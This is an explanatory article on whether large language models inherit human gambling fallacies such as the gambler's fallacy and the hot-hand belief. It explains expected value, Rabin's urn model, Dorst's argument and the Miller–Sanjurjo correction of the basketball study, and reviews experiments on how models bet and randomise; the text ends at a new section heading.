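# Do Language Models Inherit Human Gambling Fallacies from Their Training Text?

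## Gambling errors, chance and how language models are trained

Gambling fallacies are systematic mistakes people make about chance and betting. Psychologists have studied them for more than fifty years. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous collections of mostly human-written text, so they may have picked up the same mistakes. This matters in practice because companies now use these models as agents, programs that carry out tasks over many steps and may bet, trade or manage a budget.

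Four of the mistakes directly concern betting. The gambler's fallacy is the belief that an independent random event has become less likely because it has just happened several times. The hot-hand belief is the expectation that a streak will continue. It is a fallacy only where the outcomes are independent, as in roulette; a basketball player may really have good spells. An insurance bet is a side bet that pays if the main bet loses. In blackjack, it is a bet that the dealer's hidden card is worth ten. The mistake is paying more for the insurance than the protection is worth. Loss chasing means taking more risk after losing in order to win the money back.

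### Independence and expected value

Two events are independent when the outcome of one doesn't change the probability of the other. A fair coin that has landed heads five times in a row still has a probability of one half of landing heads on the sixth toss. Six heads in a row is very rare, as people who resist this often point out, but its chance of 1 in 64 is the same as that of five heads followed by a tail. Once the five heads have happened, those are the only two sequences left. The long-run share of heads can approach one half without tails catching up, because the later tosses far outnumber the early streak. After five heads and another thousand tosses, the expected count is 505 heads in 1,005, or 50.2%.

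Expected value is the average result of a bet over many repetitions, calculated by multiplying each payoff by its probability and adding the results. If a slot machine wins 30% of the time and pays three times the stake, a $1 bet returns 0.3 × $3 = $0.90 on average. Subtracting the $1 stake gives an expected value of −$0.10. Someone who bets $10 a hundred times should expect to lose about $100. A player can avoid the expected loss only by not playing. No pattern of stakes helps, because every dollar bet loses ten cents on average, whether it follows a win or a loss.

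This machine comes from *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025), which had six models play it in experiments on loss chasing. The paper also uses gambles with the same expected value but very different risk. One pays nine times the stake with probability 10%, another pays 1.8 times the stake with probability 50%, and both lose ten cents per dollar staked on average. A player with $100 who stakes $10 at a time goes broke if the first ten bets all lose, which happens about 35% of the time with the first gamble and about once in a thousand with the second. Because the expected values are equal, ranking the two gambles requires a preference about risk.

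### Belief errors and preference errors

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) describe how economists define a rational decision-maker. This is someone whose beliefs follow Bayes' law, the rule for revising a probability in light of new information, and whose preferences follow expected utility theory, which roughly means valuing final outcomes consistently and weighting each by its probability. People make a belief error when they get the probabilities wrong, and a preference error when they have the probabilities right but still choose inconsistently or wastefully.

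The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave an example of a preference error in 1979. When people are given $1,000 and then choose between a sure $500 more and an even chance of $1,000 more, most take the sure $500. When they are given $2,000 and choose between a sure loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000, most gamble. Yet both problems offer the same final sums, either $1,500 for certain or a coin toss between $1,000 and $2,000. People can make this pair of choices without misjudging a probability.

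The gambler's fallacy is a belief error, as is the hot-hand belief when outcomes are independent. Overpaying for insurance and chasing losses are usually preference errors, though a false belief can cause either.

Plain arithmetic mistakes belong in neither group. A player with sound views about chance and sensible preferences can still misread "pays three times the stake" as three dollars of profit on top of the returned dollar, calculate 0.3 × 3 − 0.7 = +0.20, and keep playing. Changing the recent results can distinguish this mistake from a fallacy about streaks, because the misreading gives +0.20 after any history, while the fallacy's effect depends on the streak.

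The distinction between beliefs and preferences matters for language models. Bini and colleagues asked twelve models, all now considered old, sixteen classic questions a hundred times each. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten belief questions correctly but gave mostly human-like, irrational answers to five of the six preference questions. Across the twelve, newer and larger models did better on belief questions and gave more human-like answers to preference questions, and a single "bias" score would have hidden both trends.

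Bets are harder to classify than answers because different errors can lead to the same bet. A gambler who doubles the stake after a loss may think a win is due (a belief error) or may just want to get back to even (a preference error). In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4.1, playing a gambler of middling wealth, bet about $30 after two or more wins and about $25 after losses. This is consistent with the hot-hand fallacy, as the study says, but the bets could also be larger after wins because the player has more money to bet with.

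There is one more possibility: beliefs and preferences may both be in order and still fail to determine the action. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied the small open model gpt-oss-20b as it moved through a grid of walls and doors. In three failures that they picked out as illustrations, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction and then moved in that direction anyway. ("Belief" here means only what a model's answers or internal activations imply about the world. The word carries no claim about experience.)

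### How training shapes a model

A language model generates text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature makes the draw more or less predictable.

A base model is trained only to predict the next piece of text, called a token. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next in a document, whether or not the document is right. If a character in a novel has watched black come up six times at roulette, a likely next line may well be that red is due. The training text also includes probability textbooks, where a likely next line is that earlier spins don't affect the next one. Next-token prediction therefore exposes a model to both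 the fallacy and its correction, and does not by itself determine which one the model will follow when it bets.

Post-training is the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. Instruction tuning trains the model on example requests paired with good answers. Reinforcement learning (RL) makes outputs more likely when they earn a higher score, which can come from people, a learned judge or an automatic check. In RL from human feedback, people rate answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the language model learns to give answers with high predicted ratings. A reasoning model has learned to write out intermediate steps before it answers, typically through training that favours correct results.

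People influence a model in at least two ways, through the text it imitates and through the answers they approve of. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, suggest that base models may capture human biases that reasoning training then overwrites. If so, a test of a finished assistant could miss biases the base model had learned.

### Four ways to test a model

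The simplest way to test a language model for the gambler's fallacy is to ask it a textbook question. Bini and colleagues gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B one that called for a probability estimate, and each model gave the rational answer in all 100 attempts. Newer models are unlikely to do worse than these older ones. However, the gambler's fallacy is a very common example in introductions to probability, so a correct answer may reflect little more than recall.

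A second method is to have the model produce a random sequence, such as a string of coin flips, and compare it with real coin flips. The usual measure is the alternation rate, the share of neighbouring outcomes that differ, which averages 0.5 for a fair coin. A higher rate means that streaks are too short, as expected from someone who thinks streaks should end. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) reports this pattern for text-davinci-003, an early OpenAI model, and a weaker version for GPT-4, but no clear sign of it for the ChatGPT of the time.

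Counting heads can't show whether a sequence of coin flips is random, since a strict alternation of heads and tails contains half of each and is perfectly predictable. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) tested the open model Gemma 4 on a game where the unexploitable strategy was an even mix of two options. The model chose whichever option the prompt listed first in all 1,440 replies. It chose each option half the time overall only because Foster had reversed the order in half of the prompts. Foster also gave six models from 2026 the exact probability with which to choose each option, and none reproduced it reliably without an outside random-number generator. Since these models failed even with the right probability in the prompt, a bad sequence is weak evidence that a model has a false belief about coins. The model may just be bad at randomising.

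Repeated betting tasks are closer to what gamblers do. The model receives a balance and the result of each bet, and decides every round whether to bet and how much. Researchers can then measure how the bet-to-balance ratio (the stake divided by the money the player has left) changes after a loss.

A model can be given the best choice and still fail this test. Lee and colleagues stated in the prompt that the slot machine had negative expected value and that stopping at once was the best choice. When LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small older model, could choose its stake each round, it still went bankrupt in 47 out of 100 games, compared with 82 without the instruction. Missing information cannot explain those 47 bankruptcies, and the model could have stopped in any round. Other models responded much better. The same instruction reduced Gemini-2.5-Flash's bankruptcies from 32 to 2, so the failure is not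 inevitable.

A model may act against an answer it has available because stating a probability and choosing a stake are different outputs, produced in different contexts, and training on the first might not carry over to the second. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, measured this "knowing-doing gap" in Gemma2 27B, another older model. The model had to choose repeatedly among buttons with unknown average rewards, using a standard formula that adds a bonus for buttons not yet tried much. Its written calculations identified the right button 87% of the time. Even after a correct calculation, it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried more often (58%) than the one the formula favoured (21%).

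The last method is to let a model manage money in something like a real market. Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *KellyBench*, gave agents a bankroll, decades of football data and real bookmakers' odds, and had them bet through the 2023–24 English Premier League season. Here nobody supplies the probabilities. The agent has to estimate them, find bets where the bookmaker's odds are too generous, and decide how much to risk. The benchmark takes its name from the Kelly criterion, a rule for the last of these steps. For a bet with win probability *p* and a profit of *r* dollars per dollar staked, the fraction of the balance to stake is

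*f* = (*rp* − (1 − *p*)) / *r*.

The slot machine has *p* = 0.3 and *r* = 2, so the Kelly fraction is −0.05 and the right stake is zero. If the machine won 40% of the time, the fraction would be 0.10, or a tenth of the balance. A gambler who maximised only expected value would stake everything on that better machine every round, and would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of surviving ten rounds. The Kelly fraction maximises the long-run growth rate of the money. It doesn't depend on the previous result, so as long as the odds stay the same, a loss is no reason to raise the bet-to-balance ratio.

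Every model that Grady and colleagues tested in spring 2026 lost money on average over five runs. The best, GPT-5.4, lost 8%. These losses are considerable evidence about how the models handle money but little evidence about fallacies, because the bookmakers' margin was around 5.3%, the rules required at least one bet (however small) per matchday, and a poor forecasting model loses money even without any error about streaks. The test's realism makes it relevant to deployment, but it also makes it hard to tell why a model failed.

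### Two claims that need different evidence

To show that models make the error, researchers need a task with a known right answer, a departure from that answer in the predicted direction, and controls for nuisances such as the order in which the prompt lists the options. Behavioural tests alone, however many researchers run, cannot establish the causal claim that models make the error because people wrote that way.

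Papers sometimes treat evidence that a model makes a gambling error as evidence that it inherited the error from its training text. *CogBias* (2026) states that "LLMs inherit these biases" and supports this with a finding that GPT models show the gambler's fallacy when predicting sequences, along with evidence that models struggle with statistical reasoning. These findings are evidence of the error, but not of its inheritance. Evidence of inheritance could include finding the error already present in the base model, or finding that it grows or shrinks when researchers change how often the error occurs in the training text.

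A test of whether models inherit the fallacies from training text would also have to exclude other causes of the same behaviour. Schmied and colleagues found that the smallest Gemma2 model, with two billion parameters, tended to repeat whichever action appeared most often in its prompt, however poor the reward. It chose that action 96% of the time, compared with 14% for the 27-billion-parameter version. In a betting game, such copying could easily be mistaken for a hot-hand belief, even though it doesn't depend on false claims about streaks in the training text. Human raters are another possible cause. If they preferred answers that sounded like their own intuitions, the error would come from their ratings rather than from the training text.

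## The gambler's fallacy: expecting a streak to end

The gambler's fallacy can be stated as an error about one equation. For independent flips and a run of any length *k*,

P(heads | *k* heads in a row) = P(heads),

and the fallacy consists in putting the left side below the right. Someone who wrongly thinks a fair coin lands heads 60% of the time, before and after any streak, has a false belief about the coin but doesn't commit the gambler's fallacy.

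People can make the same mistake when they judge whole sequences. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue give the example of believing that five coin flips are more likely to come out as 01010 than as 00001, although each has a 1 in 32 chance. They argue that the fallacy also biases high-stakes decisions outside casinos and laboratories. Tversky and Kahneman traced such judgements to a belief that even a small sample should resemble the whole population. *CogBias* puts both errors in one category, "randomness misperception".

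### Coins, cards and Rabin's urn

Expecting a streak to end is correct when each outcome makes a repeat less likely, as when cards are drawn from a deck without being replaced. A full deck holds 26 red and 26 black cards. After three red cards, 23 of the remaining 49 are red, so the chance of another red has fallen from 50% to 47%. It returns to 50% if the next three cards are black, or if the dealer puts the cards back and shuffles. The gambler's fallacy is applying this reasoning to a coin, where earlier flips don't change the odds. It is also a mistake to assume that the odds stay fixed as cards leave a deck.

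The economist Matthew Rabin turned this contrast into a model of the fallacy in 2002. *Predicting Outcomes in a Sequence of Binary Events* (Rao and Hastie, 2023) describes the model's observer as someone who knows how often the coin lands heads and updates beliefs correctly, but imagines each flip as a draw without replacement from a small urn. Suppose the urn holds five heads and five tails. The chance of heads starts at 5/10, then falls to 4/9 after one head, 3/8 after two, and 2/7, or about 29%, after three. A larger urn produces a weaker fallacy. With fifty heads and fifty tails, the chance after three heads is 47/97, or about 48%. The observer also has to refill the urn occasionally, because five heads in a row would leave none in the small one.

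The small urn fits people's behavior surprisingly well. In 1997 Rapoport and Budescu published data on people who tried to write down sequences like those of a fair coin. According to their figures, reproduced in Dorst's *Bayesians Commit the Gambler's Fallacy* (2024), people repeated an outcome 46% of the time after a streak of one, 38% after a streak of two and 30% after a streak of three. An observer who imagined a fresh urn of ten at the start of each streak would repeat the outcome 44%, 38% and 29% of the time.

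Rabin's model also explains how the same person can switch to expecting a streak to continue. Suppose the observer doesn't know whether the coin is fair or lands heads 80% of the time, and so imagines either the even urn or one with eight heads and two tails. Three heads in a row are 5.6 times as likely to come from the second urn as from the first, but the ratio is only 4.1 for real, independent flips. The observer is therefore too quick to conclude that the coin favours heads, and if the streak goes on, this conclusion can outweigh the feeling that tails is due.

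### What people do

Sundali and Croson (2006), in *Biases in casino betting*, looked for the fallacy among people betting their own money. They used 18 hours of security video from one roulette table in Reno, Nevada, covering 904 spins and 139 gamblers. Roulette suits this test because the spins are independent, unlike hands of blackjack, and nearly every bet loses the same 5.26% on average, so recent numbers give no reason to prefer one bet to another. For each gambler, Sundali and Croson estimated whether a number's past appearances made the gambler more or less likely to bet on it. They accounted for favourite numbers and for winning chips that the gambler had left on the table.

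In the analysis that worked for the most players, 48 of 93 gamblers tended to avoid numbers that had come up often, as the gambler's fallacy predicts, and the other 45 tended to favour them. The tendency was statistically significant for 19 of those who avoided such numbers and 20 of those who favoured them, when chance alone would have produced at most about five in each group. An average over all the players would have shown almost no effect because the two tendencies offset each other, even though about two in five players were clearly reacting to past numbers.

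The gamblers' choice of numbers was also linked to how they responded to their own luck. Of the 47 who bet against recent numbers, 42 placed more bets after a win, compared with only 10 of the 42 who bet on recent numbers. Sundali and Croson could not interview anyone, so the beliefs behind these bets are partly guesswork. A gambler might bet on a recent number just because it comes easily to mind, or bet more after a win because they have more money to bet.

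The even split matters for the claim that language models copy human mistakes, because people at a roulette table make two opposite mistakes. A model that imitated both faithfully might show no overall lean.

Rao and Hastie's experiments give a better idea of when people expect reversals. Their participants saw sequences of eight outcomes from a random device, a person pursuing a goal or a financial market, and predicted the next outcome. In most conditions, the longer the streak, the more strongly people expected it to continue. They leaned towards a reversal only when the source was a random device with a fixed, stated rate of 50%.

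The form of the question mattered too. Dorst reports from the same data that people put the chance of a continuation at 49.2% on average, which is nearly correct. But when they had to pick one outcome, they picked the continuation only 40% of the time. A question that asks for a probability can therefore miss a bias that a forced choice reveals. The familiar coin question that Bini and colleagues put to their older models is a weak test because it asks for a probability and mentions only that the last toss was heads.

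### Coin flips written by models

Most of the detailed evidence on models comes from asking them to produce random sequences. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* is now mainly of historical interest because its main model, text-davinci-003, has not been publicly available since January 2024. The researchers prompted models for 1,000 flips of a weighted coin with a stated chance of tails between 5% and 95%. They collected 200 sequences for each model and stated chance, and kept the first 50 flips of each sequence.

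At every setting, text-davinci-003 avoided long runs and switched between heads and tails more often than a real coin with the same bias would. The share of tails also varied too little from one sequence to the next, as if each short sequence had to match the stated rate. GPT-4's bias against streaks was weaker, but its share of tails varied even less. ChatGPT, which had no clear bias against streaks, often ended up repeating tails indefinitely when the prompt asked for mostly tails.

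A simple rule reproduces part of the text-davinci-003 pattern. If *p* is the stated chance of tails, the rule sets the chance of tails on the next flip to

2*p* − (share of tails in the last five flips),

with anything below 0 or above 1 cut off at those limits. For a fair coin that has landed tails in four of the last five flips, this gives 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The rule is a gambler's fallacy with a short memory. It doesn't account for everything, because text-davinci-003 also repeated some long stretches of flips far more often than the rule predicts.

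When the prompt set the chance of tails at exactly 50%, the models' output was mostly a strict alternation of heads and tails. At 49% or 51%, this pattern disappeared. A person who thinks tails is due after heads would be unlikely to change their mind because the coin is one percentage point off balance, so a stock response to the phrase "50%" is a more natural explanation than a belief about coins.

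The study offers two hypotheses for the over-alternation. It may be a human error inherited from "random" sequences that people made up and posted on the internet, which post-training then made easier to draw on. Alternatively, post-training may simply discourage repetition, in which case the over-alternation would not be an inherited human error.

### Current models asked to choose at random

Foster's November 2026 experiments tested six newer models, and none could randomise reliably unaided. Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning are open models of about 30 billion parameters. Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash are commercial. Haiku and Flash are their makers' smaller, cheaper lines, so the results may not carry over to the most capable models.

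Foster first had the models play a version of matching pennies. Two players, Row and Column, each choose one of two actions at the same time. Row wants the choices to match, and Column wants them to differ. Foster raised the prize that Row earns if both players choose their first action. This makes the first action look more attractive to Row, but a careful Row player should still choose it exactly half the time, because Column's prizes haven't changed and Column can profit if Row favors either action.

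With reasoning switched on and the prize multiplied by eight, all six models chose the attractive action in at least 95% of their replies. So did 96% of the people in the experiment Foster took the game from. This error is human-like but unrelated to streaks, because each game was a single round. Many of the replies Foster read included a correct calculation of the mix, followed by an argument for one action. In one reply, Gemma 4 noted that it ought to flip a coin, then continued, "But since I have to pick one."

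The second task removed the opponent and the prizes. The prompt told the model to choose one letter with a stated probability, from 1% to 99%, and otherwise to choose the other. When the two probabilities differed, models that reasoned before answering nearly always chose the more likely letter, even when its stated probability was 2/3. Haiku and Gemini did so every time, and Luna in all but 6 of 960 replies.

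These were separate conversations, so the models could not see a streak. In another version, each model made ten choices in a row and saw a list of its earlier ones. When the stated probability was one half, five of the six models switched letters between consecutive choices 80 to 99% of the time, and Nemotron did so 41% of the time. Random choices would switch 50% of the time. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, as did 46 of Qwen3.8's. Random choices would produce an even split in about 12 of 48 sequences.

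This looks like Rabin's urn, with five of each letter used up over ten draws, but the urn explains only the balance between the letters. Ten draws from a well-mixed urn of five and five would switch letters 56% of the time on average, far less often than these models did. Near-strict alternation is a simpler procedure that guarantees the right totals without taking account of what a random sequence looks like.

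Foster also offered the models a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1. A model can choose a letter with probability 1/3 by requesting a number and picking that letter if the number is below 1/3. The models used the tool in nearly every decision, and their errors almost vanished. The table gives the average gap between the stated probability and the share of choices, in percentage points.

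| Model | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 | 2.1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 3.0 |
| Gemma 4 | 17.6 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3.8 | 18.4 | 1.4 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7 | 1.0 |

Even a perfect randomiser would produce gaps of about 2.5 points with samples the size of the commercial models' and 1.3 points with the open models' larger samples, so the models did about as well as possible with the tool.

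In matching pennies the tool helped less, because the models often didn't use it. When the prize was large, Gemma 4 called the random-number tool in only 7% of its decisions. Foster estimates that an opponent who had studied a model's choices could still earn 4 to 14% more against Gemma 4, Qwen3.8, Nemotron or Gemini than against an unexploitable player. There was no clear gain against Haiku or Luna.

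### Why a bad sequence doesn't reveal a false belief

Besides poor randomising, there are two more reasons not to infer a belief about coins from a sequence that alternates too much. One is that predicting a coin and writing a sequence are different tasks. A model predicting a coin guesses an outcome that the coin determines, whereas a model writing a sequence determines each outcome itself. Foster's task involved no coin, only an instruction to choose letters with certain probabilities. Alternating is a poor way to follow that instruction, but we can't infer from it what the model would expect from a coin that someone else was tossing.

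The other reason is that models generate text by predicting it, so the probability a model gives to the word "tails" after "heads, heads, heads" is a prediction about text. Suppose the training text contained many sequences invented by people who behaved like Rapoport and Budescu's participants. After three heads, the next word in those sequences would be "tails" about 70% of the time. A model that predicted this text perfectly would also write "tails" about 70% of the time, and it could still answer correctly that a fair coin has a 50% chance of tails.

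What models write about random outcomes they didn't generate is more relevant. After a run of losses in Lee and colleagues' slot-machine games, some models described recent results as a hot or cold streak. Such remarks treat independent outcomes as connected, but they don't identify the gambler's fallacy in particular, because a model that calls the machine "cold" could expect either more losses or a win.

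### Can a rational observer expect reversals?

Dorst argues that people who expect streaks to end may not be reasoning badly, because outside casinos, people rarely know that outcomes are independent. Dorst considers an observer who knows that two outcomes are equally common in the long run but allows for three kinds of process. In a Steady process, the outcomes are independent. In a Switchy process, a streak becomes more likely to end as it grows, as with cards drawn from a deck. In a Sticky process, a streak becomes more likely to continue as it grows, as when each success makes the next more likely.

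The observer's estimate that a streak will continue is an average over the three:

P(continue) = P(Switchy) × (0.5 − *c*) + P(Steady) × 0.5 + P(Sticky) × (0.5 + *c*).

Here *c* grows with the streak. In Dorst's main example it is 0.08 after one outcome, 0.16 after two in a row and 0.24 after three, with a maximum of 0.40. If the observer gives Switchy and Steady a probability of 40% each and Sticky 20%, the estimated chance that a streak of three continues is 0.4 × 0.26 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.74, or about 45%. In general, the observer expects a reversal whenever Switchy seems more likely than Sticky.

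Observers who start with equal confidence in the three kinds of process and apply Bayes' law tend to end up favouring Switchy, even when the process is really Steady. For example, if the first of four fair coin flips lands heads, eight sequences are equally likely. Six of them favour Switchy over Sticky, and the other two, HHHH and HTTT, favour Sticky. This happens because most sequences consist mainly of short runs, which are evidence for a Switchy process, though weaker evidence than the rare long streaks give for a Sticky one.

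Dorst's simulated observers soon learn the truth if they have perfect memory. After 150 flips, they are on average about 95% sure that the process is Steady, and they put the chance of a fourth identical outcome at 49%. Observers with limited memory continue to expect a reversal. Those who have seen 1,000 flips, but remember only the number of heads in each block of 50, put the chance of a fourth identical outcome at 45.8%. The simulations also match some details of human behaviour. For example, observers who have seen 50 flips increasingly expect a reversal as a new streak grows to three, but by the time it reaches eight they put the chance of a continuation at 62%.

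The result requires some build-up in the Switchy and Sticky processes, though Dorst finds it with several speeds and strengths of build-up. If the chance of a switch depended only on the last flip, Switchy and Sticky would be mirror images, and the observer would not tend to favour either.

### When the problem states that outcomes are independent

Critics can object that this defence doesn't cover the textbook cases, where the observer is told that the flips are independent. An observer who accepts this gives Steady a probability of 100%. The formula then yields a 50% chance of tails after any streak, so the observer has no reason to expect tails.

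Dorst has two replies. First, nobody can both know that the flips are independent and expect a reversal, because knowing they are independent means knowing that a reversal is no more likely than a continuation. People who expect a reversal must lack that knowledge or fail to use it. Second, it can be reasonable to doubt even casino equipment. Slot machines can change their payouts, some roulette wheels have had slight biases, and a flipped coin caught in the hand lands with the same side up as when it started about 51% of the time.

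The first reply explains how the error is possible but doesn't excuse it, because failing to use a fact stated in the problem is still a mistake. The second is true but doesn't favour reversals. If someone tosses the coin again with the same side facing up, the 51% figure makes a repeat slightly more likely. Rao and Hastie's findings are also a problem for Dorst's argument, since people leaned towards reversals for a random device with a known, fixed rate, where doubt about the process should be smallest. Dorst can reply that experience teaches people to rule out Sticky before Switchy. But the device was an urn, and each ball was returned after it was drawn, which leaves no mechanism for a Switchy process. Dorst's argument is most persuasive for elections, stock prices and parking spaces, and weakest for the coins and wheels used in gambling.

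Unlike Dorst's forgetful observers, a language model usually has the whole sequence in its prompt, along with any statement that the flips are independent, and its training text explains independence many times. Limited memory therefore does little to justify expecting a streak to end. Uncertainty about the process can still justify some expectation, because many prompts describe a game without explaining how it works. If a prompt reports only that a machine has lost five times, a small lean in either direction may be reasonable. Dorst's simulations suggest that "small" means roughly a few percentage points after a streak of three. An estimate of 70% for a reversal would need some other explanation.

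A model may also have good reason to doubt what the prompt says. In *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, an older OpenAI model, almost always continued a three-flip pattern that had already repeated many times, even when the prompt described a fair coin. It is sensible to conclude that a coin isn't fair after 39 flips in a perfect pattern, but not after three heads in a row.

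Researchers could test Rabin's account against Dorst's by showing a model the same streaks from an outside source, with and without a clear statement that the outcomes are independent. If the model predicted reversals only without the statement, the result would fit Dorst's explanation. If it predicted them in both cases, the result would fit Rabin's, in which people treat outcomes as draws from an urn without replacement.

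The test would also have to make the error cost money. On a fair coin, a model that always guesses tails after three heads wins as often as any other player, so the guess alone proves little. A model that nearly always picks the likelier option, as Foster's did, could also choose tails every time even if it assigned tails only a slightly higher probability. A better test would offer a lower payout for betting on the reversal. Suppose a winning bet returns $2.00 on heads and $1.90 on tails. A player trying to earn the most on average should choose tails only if they think its chance is above 51.3%. If a model chose heads at the start but tails after three heads, despite being told that the flips were independent, that would be much stronger evidence of the gambler's fallacy than any sequence it wrote itself.

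## The hot hand: expecting a streak to continue

The hot-hand belief is the opposite of the gambler's fallacy. Someone who holds it puts P(heads | *k* heads in a row) above P(heads), while the gambler's fallacy puts it below. Both are equally wrong for independent flips of a coin with known odds. But when the odds are unknown or can change, a streak is evidence about them, and a sound forecaster raises the probability that the streak will continue.

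The adjustment that a streak justifies can be small. Suppose a basketball player makes 60% of shots on good days and 40% on bad days, and the two are equally common. Three hits in a row are about 3.4 times as likely on a good day, so after such a streak there is a 77% chance that today is a good day. That raises the chance of hitting the next shot from 50% to 55%. A fan who estimates 75% is right that the player is more likely to score, but badly overestimates the increase.

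A player who doesn't know a slot machine's odds also has some reason to think better of it after several wins. *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* used machines with undisclosed odds that were either fixed or changed randomly. GPT-4.1 bet more after wins when it played a gambler of middling wealth, and this may have been partly sound. When it played a poor gambler, its bets stayed low and steady regardless of streaks, so bet size is a poor guide to what the model expected.

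### How expecting reversals can lead to a belief in streaks

In Rabin's urn example, one mistaken idea can make a person expect first a reversal and then a continuation. *The Gambler's and Hot-Hand Fallacies* (Rabin and Vayanos, 2010) extends the idea to situations where the odds may change. Its main example is an investor watching a mutual fund, whose returns depend on the manager's ability and on luck. The investor wrongly thinks that luck tends to reverse, so that a manager of average ability should hardly ever have a long run of good results. The investor therefore takes a long run as proof of talent and expects it to continue.

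If the investor is certain that the manager is average and always will be, only the gambler's fallacy appears. The investor then expects the next return to differ from the average by

−*α* × (last return + *δ* × the one before + *δ*² × the one before that + …),

where each return is measured from the average, *α* is the strength of the fallacy and *δ* is how slowly it fades. Rabin and Vayanos estimate from Rapoport and Budescu's invented coin flips that *α* is about 0.2 and *δ* about 0.7. After one return 10 points above average, this investor expects the next to be 2 points below. After three such returns in a row, the expected shortfall is 4.4 points. The same happens with a coin that people know to be fair.

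The hot-hand belief appears when the investor thinks that managers come and go and may differ in ability. A good return then raises the investor's estimate of the current manager's ability, but it also makes the investor expect bad luck. In the case Rabin and Vayanos plot, the higher estimate of ability fades by 40% each period and the expected bad luck by 70%. After one good return, the expected bad luck slightly outweighs the higher estimate of ability. Over a long streak, the evidence of ability builds up, while the expected bad luck from the early returns mostly fades. The investor therefore expects short streaks to end and long ones to continue, even if every return is independent.

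Knowing more can make an investor's forecasts worse. An investor who rules nothing out ends up believing that a new manager arrives every period. This belief is false, but it makes the forecasts correct, because the investor expects luck to reverse only for the same manager. An investor who knows that managers stay longer can't believe this and develops the hot-hand belief instead.

Rabin and Vayanos expect belief in a hot hand mainly where people are unsure how the results arise, as is common with human skill. *Factors Affecting Perceptions of Random Events* (Bradley, 2024) reports an experiment that is hard to reconcile with this account. Bradley showed 201 people sequences of 14 coin flips and told them truthfully that the flips were fair and independent. When they bet on the next flip, they tended to favour a reversal. When they were paid to estimate accurately how often heads would come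 next, the same people tended to favour a continuation. In Rabin and Vayanos's model, someone who fully accepted the stated odds should show only the gambler's fallacy, so Bradley suggests that people partly doubted the odds when they estimated frequencies.

### The basketball study and its correction

Basketball was the standard example of a hot-hand fallacy for three decades. In 1985 Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky had 26 players from Cornell University's teams take shots, usually 100 each, from a distance where each player would make about half. The players made 49% of their shots after three or more hits in a row and 45% after three or more misses. Chance could easily produce such a gap, and the researchers concluded the hot hand was an illusion.

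Miller and Sanjurjo (2018), in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, found an error in the comparison. The comparison relies on the assumption that a player with no hot hand would do equally well, on average, after hits and after misses. This is false for a short series, as three flips of a fair coin can show. Of the eight equally likely sequences, six contain a flip that comes after a head (all but TTT and TTH).

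| Sequence | Flips that follow a head | Heads among them | Share of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHH | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| HHT | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| HTH | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| HTT | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| THH | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| THT | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The average of the last column is 2.5/6, or about 42%, even though the flips are independent. Across all the sequences, eight flips follow a head, and four of them are heads. The average is too low because it weights each sequence equally, however many flips follow a head in it. The two heads in HHH together count only as much as the single tail in HTT.

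Miller and Sanjurjo describe how someone could sell tickets for an unfair bet. The seller flips a coin four times and looks only at the flips that immediately follow a head. A ticket pays $10 if more than half of those flips are heads and nothing if fewer than half are. If exactly half are heads, or if no flip follows a head, the seller starts again. The ticket seems to be worth $5, but its expected value is $4.

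If a player takes 100 shots, each with a 50% chance of going in, the hit rate after three hits should be about 8 percentage points lower than the rate after three misses. The Cornell players' hit rate was slightly higher after three hits than after three misses. When Miller and Sanjurjo corrected for each player's own shooting percentage, the average gap rose from 3 points to 13, with a standard error of 4.7. Of the 25 players they could compare, 19 shot better after hits. A 13-point gap is about the difference between the median and the best three-point shooter in the 2015–16 NBA season.

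So the fans were right that the hot hand exists, though Miller and Sanjurjo acknowledge that they may still have overestimated or underestimated it. Hot streaks among players are also no reason to expect streaks in roulette.

### Scoring a model's streak errors

Researchers who test language models can easily repeat the 1985 mistake. Suppose they ask a model for many sequences of 100 coin flips, calculate the share of heads after five heads in a row in each sequence, and average the shares. A perfect randomiser would average about 35%, which looks like a strong gambler's fallacy. A model that favoured continuations might average 50% and look unbiased. The alternation rate avoids this problem because it counts every neighbouring pair of flips.

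A model's prediction success rate can mislead in the same way. Suppose a model can choose when to predict, and always predicts a reversal after a streak. Each guess is no better than a coin toss, but its success rate per series will average above 50%, so the gambler's fallacy would look like skill.

One remedy is to pool the flips from many sequences before calculating the share, which makes the bias vanish as the number of sequences grows. Another is to shuffle each sequence many times and compare the original with the shuffled versions. Any bias in the measure affects both equally, so a difference between them must come from the order of the outcomes.

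Counting phrases in a model's explanations is no more reliable, because the list that Lee and colleagues used to detect the gambler's fallacy includes both a win that is "due" and a "hot streak", which describes the hot hand instead.

### Forecasting the next value in a series

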